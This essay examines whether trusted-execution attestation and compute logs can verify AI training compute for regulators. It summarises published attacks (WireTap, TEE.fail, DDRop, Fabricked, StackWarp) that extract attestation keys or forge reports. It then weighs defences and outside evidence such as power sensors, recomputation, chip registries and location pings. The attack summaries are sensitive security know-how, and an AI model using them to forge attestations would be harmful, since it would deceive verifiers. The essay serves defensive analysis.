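Using the WireTap attack, researchers extracted the attestation key of an SGX machine that Intel's checks still rated as fully trusted. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, this took 45 minutes. With the key, they could decrypt private data across the Phala and Secret networks. They could also fake proofs of storage on Crust, a blockchain network whose nodes must show they are storing files. Battering RAM, an attack from a separate team, mainly undermines the integrity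 of protected memory rather than its secrecy.

TEE.fail extended the WireTap team's work to newer machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and could then sign reports for programs that had no TEE protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. It also says that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. On AMD's latest server chips, Chuang's team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

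In the result most directly relevant to AI, Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and passed Nvidia's confidential-computing checks while running workloads without any protection. They did not have to break the GPU. They told SecurityWeek for *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* that Nvidia's scheme relies on the confidential virtual machine beside the GPU as its trust anchor, so GPU attestation fails along with the CPU's. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they also said they could return incorrect output while faking a successful attestation. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside research.

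DDRop doesn't require extracting a key from the hardware. It makes the processor read old data from memory as if it were current. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to give a virtual machine they controlled the launch measurement of a trusted one. The hardware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. They could also read another virtual machine's private memory, but only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Forging the measurement also worked in the stricter mode.

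DDRop exploits a lack of freshness in working memory, which until now has been a problem with files on the operator's disk. Asad and Grunseid say that TEEs detect attempts to restore old contents of working memory, but De Meulemeester and colleagues show that current server chips don't detect such attempts by someone with physical access. The chipmakers left out this protection so that their encryption could cover the large memories of cloud servers. The processor can confirm that a piece of memory is encrypted but not that it holds the latest value.

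### What Intel and AMD promise

Intel and AMD both exclude attacks of this kind from their threat models, the lists of attackers their products are meant to withstand. After WireTap, Intel recommended running servers in secure physical environments and choosing cloud providers with independent physical security, according to The Hacker News. Intel did not plan to list the attack in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In its announcement on *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research did not change its position and listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and Xeon 6 as affected.

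AMD likewise announced no plans for mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) or in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its bulletin on a physical attack reported by a team that included De Meulemeester.

An update could not easily have fixed the problem. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption engine of existing processors through microcode, the low-level software that chipmakers can update after sale. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future, so a server bought this year may stay exposed for as long as it is in use.

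AMD has been more flexible when an update could help. Its August 2026 bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), described an attack for which AMD had released firmware updates, even though the attack needs physical access and falls outside the threat model. When a researcher reported extracting a key from an older Intel platform in March 2026, Intel (2026) replied that the test systems lacked recent updates and did not follow its recommended configuration. That reply would not apply to TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated servers.

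The exclusion makes sense for the usual customer, who rents a machine in a large data centre and relies on the owner to guard it. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, even though the vendors rely on the operator for physical security. Compute governance would have the same problem, because a regulator would have to trust hardware that the vendors don't protect against physical attacks by the operator who holds it.

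### Attacks through software alone

An operator may be able to forge attestations without opening the machine. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) presents a software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that a malicious host can carry out. It let the researchers read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack succeeded on every attempt, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The researchers confirmed it on Zen 5, which was AMD's latest generation of server processors when they published.

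AMD learned of the Fabricked flaw in August 2025, released firmware to fix it on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server chips between November 26 and December 15, and published the details in April 2026. AMD's bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), gives the minimum version number that a patched machine should include in its attestation report. A verifier can therefore refuse reports from machines without the fix, which matters because the operator decides when to install updates.

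StackWarp, another software attack on SEV-SNP, lets a malicious host interfere with a program inside a confidential virtual machine. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues describe it in *StackWarp*, and CISPA, the German research centre where they work, lists demonstrations against remote logins, administrator privileges and cryptographic keys. A launch measurement would not reveal such interference because it covers only the software as it was when the machine started.

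AMD rated StackWarp low or medium in severity, depending on the version of the scoring system. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, the microcode fix came out in July 2025, six months before the public bulletin. CISPA describes processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected, while AMD lists fixes only for server chips from Zen 3 onwards. AMD's list is probably shorter because Zen 3 was the first generation to offer SEV-SNP.

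In May 2026, AMD (2026) published two more flaws, which researchers at ETH Zurich had reported. One could let a privileged attacker run code on the security processor that underpins SEV-SNP. AMD had already released firmware fixes for both in late 2025, but in September 2026 it removed the version numbers that would help a verifier recognise a patched machine from its bulletin on the flaws. The same month, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software attack that can forge attestation reports on SEV-SNP.

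Patches make these flaws shorter-lived than the physical ones, but a patch protects only later records, and a compute log may cover years of work. If researchers discover in 2028 that operators could have forged attestations in 2026, the signatures on the 2026 entries will still be valid, and a regulator will have to decide how far to trust those entries.

### False entries on a shared record

A ledger can't detect a false entry that has a valid signature. If an operator signs a false compute record with a stolen key, the ledger will keep it unaltered and show every reader the same copy. A witness will still confirm that the log has only grown, and a Merkle proof will show that it contains the entry. WireTap's result on Crust is a real example, since that network's record would have contained proofs of storage for files that nobody was storing.

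Stolen keys cause a different problem when the members of a quorum are themselves enclaves. A member whose key is in the operator's hands can send false messages, which many protocols assume cannot happen. The designs discussed earlier differ in how many such members they tolerate:

| Design | Lying members it can tolerate |
|---|---|
| ROTE | Up to f, in a group of f + 2u + 1, where u members may be silent |
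| Proteus | Every machine on a compromised platform, up to f_safe machines, for entries that have passed the audit |
| Tendermint blockchains, such as Secret Network and Oasis | Less than a third of the voting power |
| Log with M witnesses and a threshold of t cosignatures | Up to 2t − M − 1 witnesses |
| Narrator, Nimble, CCF, TEE-Rex | None, since they assume that every TEE runs the correct program |

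Tolerating lying members protects the order of a log's entries but doesn't ensure that the entries are true. In a group that can survive one lying member, the honest members will still agree on the log's latest state, including any false total the operator's enclave has put in it.

The numbers in the table also hold only if someone knows who the members are. In an open network, any machine with a valid attestation can join. According to the Ritual employee's post, WireTap's discoverers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. If forged attestations can create members, a limit of one lying member in four gives little assurance, because nobody knows how many of the four are real.

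### Guarded data centres and proof of location

Vendors respond to physical attacks by keeping attackers out of the building, which is a good defence against strangers. The forum post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. It argues that an interposer attack there would be "loud" because obtaining the equipment, getting it past the guards, fitting it to a live system and retrieving the data would involve several people, who might leave traces or talk.

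Physical security is a poor defence against the owner, who employs the guards and decides which technicians may open which machines. A whistleblower could still expose the tampering, but few people may need to know about it. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that their device takes minutes to install and needs only one visit, after which the rest of the attack happens in software.

Custody helps more if a developer rents its chips from an independent cloud company, because the developer then doesn't have physical control of the hardware. But the cloud company must have no stake in hiding the run, and some of the largest developers train in their own data centres. One reader of the post objected that it seemed to end in trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The post's author replied that their custody closes the gap in physical protection today, but conceded that a government could still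 compel them to give access.

A verifier also has to know that the machine is in the guarded building, but attestation covers only software and hardware type, not location. According to the post, anyone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a TDX report that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a client's connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the client noticing. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected systems in use, including WhatsApp's Private Processing.

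### Ownership endorsements and permission to join

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is meant to link an attestation report to a physical location. Each processor has an identifier that appears in its attestation reports. The data-centre owner signs a statement that it controls the processor with that identifier, and a verifier checks the statement together with the report. Any hosting company could sign such statements, not only the largest clouds. When the forum post appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent.

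If the owner is the party under scrutiny, it would be vouching for its own machines. Its signature would truthfully confirm that it controls them, but that control is what worries the regulator. The endorsement would not show whether someone had opened a machine. It would still be somewhat useful as an inventory, because the regulator could reject reports from any processor that no owner had declared and hold a named company responsible for each report it accepted.

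Someone other than the owner could vouch for the hardware instead. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain projects, sends people to verify that particular machines are under a named provider's control. Its specification also describes automated checks and continuous monitoring, but only the human checks were in operation when the post appeared, and the post describes those as too slow for large numbers of processors. If each of the 12,500 virtual machines in a run on 100,000 chips had its own server, one inspector spending five minutes on each would need more than 1,000 hours, or about 26 working weeks, to check them all once.

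Many networks have responded to the attacks by restricting who may join. WireTap's discoverers recommended this, and according to the post, every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them. Secret Network, for example, automatically admits machines that Microsoft confirms, in a signed statement, are in its cloud, but requires approval for others. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, which is to admit only individually listed processors known to be in secure locations.

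Restricting membership to an approved list works well for the machines that store or order compute records. A regulator can choose members that the operator does not own, so keys the operator has stolen give it no votes. This does not work for the meter, which has to be in or beside the chips it measures. The operator's machines must be on the list for their work to be recorded, but listing them does not make them any harder to open.

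### Sealed hardware and repeated checks

A tamper-evident enclosure, like the one in Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG design, directly addresses the operator's physical access. Unlike guards, it does not depend on the operator's good behaviour between inspections. Of the defences against these attacks, it best fits cases where the operator is the suspect, but it is also one of the furthest from use.

On today's servers, an enclosure around the GPU alone would not have stopped TEE.fail, which defeated GPU attestation through the CPU's memory. The enclosure would have to cover the CPU and its memory too, or the meter would have to work without relying on the CPU's attestation. FlexHEG aims for the second option by giving the guarantee processor its own view of the traffic entering the chip.

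Repairs complicate this, because hardware faults often interrupt large runs, as they did during Meta's Llama 3 training. If technicians have to break a seal to replace a faulty part, an operator will have many legitimate reasons to open machines, and an inspector who finds a broken seal will learn little from it. A regulator could require a witness for each repair, or require the operator to remove any opened machine from the approved list until someone has inspected it.

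Inspectors could also look for interposers, but the operator could remove one before a visit and keep any keys already stolen with it. Interposers have also become harder to detect remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, while their own runs at full speed.

Intel's endorsement scheme partly remedies stolen keys. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsements, so reports forged under the old identity no longer match its current identity. An inspector could examine a machine, watch the reset, seal the machine and endorse its new identity. That would limit how long a stolen key stayed useful, but it would not repair entries signed before the reset. DDRop, which makes the hardware itself sign a false measurement, would also work again if someone broke the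 seal and reinstalled the device.

Hardware that can withstand tampering by its owner without seals or visits is a longer-term hope. The forum post describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, which is researching chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing such a chip tends to destroy the variations, and the key with them. Developing the signing component alone is a four-year research programme.

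### More operators, stronger integrity, weaker secrecy

Several independent operators might be trustworthy as a group even if no single operator's hardware is. The forum post argues that relying on several operators helps integrity but harms secrecy. If N operators run the same workload, a single honest one is enough to reveal that the results differ. But if they all hold the same secret, any dishonest operator can leak it.

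A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can get. Suppose each operator is compromised with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that no honest operator is left to notice a false result is

pᴺ

and the chance that at least one operator leaks the secret is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.1, a single operator carries a 10 percent risk of an unnoticed false result and a 10 percent risk of a leak. With five operators, the chance that a false result goes unnoticed falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance of a leak rises to 41 percent. These figures assume that the operators are independent, and real operators are not fully so. If all five use the same type of processor, one new software flaw could compromise them all, and the chance of an unnoticed false result would be much higher than 1 in 100,000.

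Splitting the secret so that no operator holds all of it can restore some of the lost secrecy. According to the post, this slows the computation and adds network traffic. The post leaves open how to combine secrecy with many operators in different countries.

Hashes of a compute log reveal little about its contents, so dozens of organisations in different countries can hold them, which makes it harder for anyone to replace the log later. The hashes don't show whether the readings in the log are true. A second operator can contradict a false reading only by repeating some of the work, as an auditor would when checking a training transcript. This requires the developer's model weights and training data, the secrets a developer has most reason to keep from other companies and governments.

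## Missing records and evidence from outside the chip

The defences discussed so far protect only records that exist. A log can be genuine, current and free of conflicting versions and still omit work that nobody submitted to it. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips, of which 8,000 report to a metering enclave. An auditor could check every signature and hash from those 8,000, find no fault, and learn nothing about the other 2,000.

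The International Atomic Energy Agency checks separately whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt this approach to computing. To establish completeness, a verifier has to show that the operator's declared clusters did no large amount of undeclared work and that the operator has no large undeclared clusters. An operator with something to hide would exploit the weakest check, so even a perfect log adds little if nobody counts the chips. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that the system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part.

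### Turning silence into a visible gap

With sequence numbers, as with a hash chain, a verifier can detect a missing entry in the middle of a log, but can detect missing entries at the end only if it knows the latest number. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep, in secure storage, a count of the signed workload statements it has produced. When the verifier asks for the count, the chip would sign it together with a fresh nonce. The count is another monotonic counter, used here to expose withheld records instead of old state.

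Such a count covers only the work that the metering software measured. Baker and colleagues therefore propose another counter, built into the hardware, that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. A reading above zero would show that the chip had been running unmonitored, though not what it had been doing.

Check-ins add a deadline for handing over records. In one version, chips regularly submit their signed statements and lose some functions if they don't receive a confirmation in time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes operating licences that expire after a fixed time or number of operations. The regulator could make renewal depend on the chip reporting its activity, and could deliver the new licence on a physical drive if the site has no network connection.

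A deadline shows that a report is missing but not why, as with the summaries in Mih's log design. The cause could be a cut cable, a power failure, a broken chip or a deliberate omission. The entries the operator submits afterwards can narrow down the possibilities. If they are numbered without gaps and cover the whole period, the network connection probably failed while the meter kept working. If there are no entries for three hours, the operator may say the chips had no power.

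The log can't show whether the chips were off for those three hours, as the operator claims, but an electricity meter could. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so three hours at full load would use about 390 megawatt-hours. A meter reading near that figure would contradict the operator's claim.

The proposals differ in how they respond to a gap. Under the check-in rule proposed by Gomes, a missed report restricts the hardware without shutting it down. Baker and colleagues suggest a gradual escalation for any ambiguous finding:

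1. The verifier asks for clarification, preferably through a standing commission of experts like those in some arms-control treaties.
2. It investigates the particular site or team more closely, for example by checking a larger random sample.
3. It asks for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows.
4. In extreme cases, it demands that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation, despite the high economic cost.

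The verifier's allies could also impose partial penalties, so that an operator can't hide a serious violation behind a series of small, ambiguous ones. This approach suits large clusters, where faults are common. Automatic restrictions take effect faster, but they would sometimes punish an honest operator for an outage, and they give whoever issues the confirmations power over another party's chips. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise for rival states, in which a known set of the operator's own chips issues the licences. The verifier monitors every request and can see which chips are active, but can't disable them.

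### Ratings for five kinds of outside evidence

Telling an outage from an omission requires evidence from outside the meter. The table compares five sources of such evidence. Scher and Thiergart rate a method "high" if they know of no major technological obstacle, and "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Their time estimates cover both design and introduction. They assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11, 2001 attacks, and say they have low confidence in most of the ratings.

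| Evidence | What it measures | Claim it can contradict | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | Which program the chips ran | Medium, 2–5 years for FlexHEG devices that monitor chips (Scher and Thiergart); analysis of the samples unsolved (Baker and colleagues) |
| Power and other analog sensors | Electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals | When the chips were active and roughly how much they computed | High, under 2 years for recognising approved workloads (Scher and Thiergart); sensors and workload models still need development (Baker and colleagues) |
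| Recomputation | Whether sampled parts of a run give the declared results | How the developer produced the model | Medium, 1–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Chain of custody | Each chip's owner and location from factory to destruction | How many chips the operator has | Existing chips are the main difficulty (both) |
| Inspections | Which chips are at a site, and whether someone has tampered with them | The declared number and identity of the chips | High, under 1 year for counting chips (Scher and Thiergart) |

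Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to circumvent all the technical methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially. They wrote that most of the problems they list had received little or no work as of early 2025.

### Network taps

A network tap is a device that copies some of the data passing between parts of a cluster. Because it is separate from the AI chip, designers can keep it simple, and both sides can examine it before installation. FlexHEG, which has an interlock between the chip and the network, is closely related.

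A tap would reveal the most next to the chip, where data moves at around a terabyte per second. But manufacturers often package the memory together with the chip and keep the links between chips proprietary, so adding a tap there would mean redesigning some of the machine's most advanced parts. Connections between servers are slower, at about 100 gigabytes per second, and easier to modify, but a tap there captures less of what the chips do. At these speeds, a one-terabyte drive would fill in one to ten seconds, so the tap can keep only a random sample.

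The sample would include kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs. The verifier could rerun some of these to confirm that their instructions do what they appear to do. It would then have to establish that the kernels and data fit the program the operator declared, and no other. Baker and colleagues call this step an unsolved problem. They suggest either predicting the traffic from the declared program or reconstructing the program from the traffic.

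Taps also conflict with the TEEs that would sign the compute record. Confidential computing can encrypt the data travelling between chips, which would make the tapped data unreadable. If the hardware permits it, the operator could share the keys with analysis chips that it supervises. Otherwise, Baker and colleagues suggest leaving confidential computing off in normal operation and using it only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware. That would rule out an attested log of the whole run, so with current designs a regulator may have to choose between tap data and attested logs for much of a cluster.

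### Power sensors and unexplained chip-hours

Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as power draw or heat. Their simplest use is to count chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were active. An electricity meter on each server could do this, with cameras and inspections to detect tampering.

Converting energy into operations is much harder. If P(t) is a chip's power draw at time t, and e(t) is the number of operations it performs per joule of energy, then

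total operations = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

A meter measures P(t), but e(t) changes with the kind of workload, the clock speed, the temperature and the wear on the chip. The time of day can also matter, as Meta reported that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day.

The verifier can avoid this conversion by comparing chip-hours instead, a form of compute accounting. It first estimates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

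expected chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into useful work. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and sensors detect 10,000 chips active for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the verifier assumes a utilisation of 50 percent. The declared run should have taken about 5.6 million chip-hours, which leaves 1.6 million unexplained. At the same utilisation, those hours could supply another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 30 percent of the AI Act's threshold.

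However, an honest developer whose software reached a utilisation of only 39 percent would have the same gap. Utilisation can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier estimate what utilisation is achievable in practice and help developers reach it, with compensation if necessary. Scher and Thiergart point out a similar problem with counting operations. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they might perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a run that the developer honestly declares as 10²⁵.

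Scher and Thiergart give a more optimistic rating to a method that does not require the verifier to calculate the total. An inspector gets temporary access to the code, confirms that the chips are running an approved workload, and records their power draw and network activity. The inspector then monitors only these measurements and asks to see the code again if they change significantly. Scher and Thiergart think that without the initial access, an operator could probably disguise one kind of work as another. They also say it is unclear how stable the measurements would be over time.

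Since the estimates are imprecise, Baker and colleagues think these sensors work best when a small share of undeclared computing is not a major concern. Greater precision might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Because the sensors would be in the operator's building, the verifier would need to inspect a random sample of them for tampering, and their stored readings would need the same protection against rollback as the enclave's log.

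### Recomputing parts of a training run

An auditor checks a training transcript by picking two neighbouring checkpoints at random, retraining from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and comparing the result with the later one.

If a fraction q of the segments is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is approximately

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

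If 10 percent of the segments are false, checking 20 segments gives an 88 percent chance of finding a false one. If only one in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to 2 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore want to combine recomputation with low-compute tests on every segment.

Matching results also don't prove that the developer obtained the weights in the declared way, since someone might construct a transcript afterwards to fit them. To make this harder, the developer can, for example, use verifiably random starting weights and a verifiably random order of training data, and the auditor can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it most recently learned from, as real checkpoints tend to. By 2025, researchers had carried out only limited experiments on these defences. A random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data during training, as in some forms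 of reinforcement learning.

Honest results may also differ slightly, because GPUs can add numbers in different orders and so round them differently. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of a false transcript. The auditor also needs computers that neither side can misuse. Baker and colleagues propose a small trusted cluster where the verifier supplies and secures the machines, and the developer controls what information leaves the building.

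Of the five kinds of evidence, recomputation gives the most detailed check on a declared run, and it could expose a false total that an enclave had signed. It can't reveal a run the developer never declared. To look for one, the auditor has to add up the chip-hours of all the verified runs and compare the sum with the total from the sensors.

### Counting and following the chips

That total is meaningful only if the verifier knows how many chips the operator has. A chain of custody records each chip's owner and location from the factory until someone destroys it. New chips are relatively easy to track because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. But millions of AI chips were already in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. They think a registry of owners and locations could begin within a year, with inspectors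 checking its entries.

Inspectors can detect missing chips without checking every one. If 1 percent of the chips in a registry are missing from their declared sites, a random check of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one absence. For this to work, the operator must be unable to predict the sample, and the chips' identifiers must be difficult to copy. Cameras and controls at the doors can show whether chips move between visits.

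Inspections at declared sites provide little evidence about undeclared ones. Satellite images may show large buildings under construction, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the images are enough to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Undeclared clusters matter more as developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites, because each site is harder to notice. Both papers therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret buildings.

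People can also report computing that left no record. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as the methods closest to ready, since other industries already use them. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and many of them would probably have noticed if the declared run looked nothing like their work. How well this works depends on how many people have to know about a violation and how loyal they are. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people may be able to report violations.

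### Chip tracking in American law

American lawmakers have focused on where chips are because they want to stop smuggling to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify the location of exported chips.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. As far as practicable, the mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be physical or built into the hardware or software. The Commerce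 Department would choose among several options, which *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists as inspections, company attestations and signals that reveal a chip's location. A company attestation here presumably means a statement by the company, not a report signed by the chip.

Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text provides for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The objection seems sound because an operator who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

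The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America. The disagreement could affect what the law requires in practice, because the committee's text calls for techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law.

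Supporters hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Committee members still wanted the measures included then, and no final text of the defence bill had been reported.

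### What a location check shows about usage

A report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assesses five tracking methods in detail: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about the report. To be effective, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

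In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, and measurements from several servers narrow down where it could be.

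The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. They still saw serious limitations in pings and recommended adding inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Scher and Thiergart also consider pings technically straightforward, but estimated in 2024 that introducing them would take two to four years. They worried that well-resourced states might extract a chip's private key and use it to make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so pings may be good enough against smugglers but not against governments.

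Even an accurate location reveals very little about how a chip is used. A ping shows that a device holding the chip's key was running, connected and within a certain area at that moment, but not how many operations the chip performed, which model it was training or who was renting it. A chip in the right data centre could still be part of an undeclared run. The bill would also cover only chips abroad, so it would not help a regulator count the chips that American companies use at home.

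Location checks can still help with compute accounting. If a registry lists 10,000 chips at a site and all of them respond from the right area, the verifier has better reason to assume that 7.2 million chip-hours were available there in a 30-day month. The verifier needs other evidence to determine how the operator used those chip-hours.
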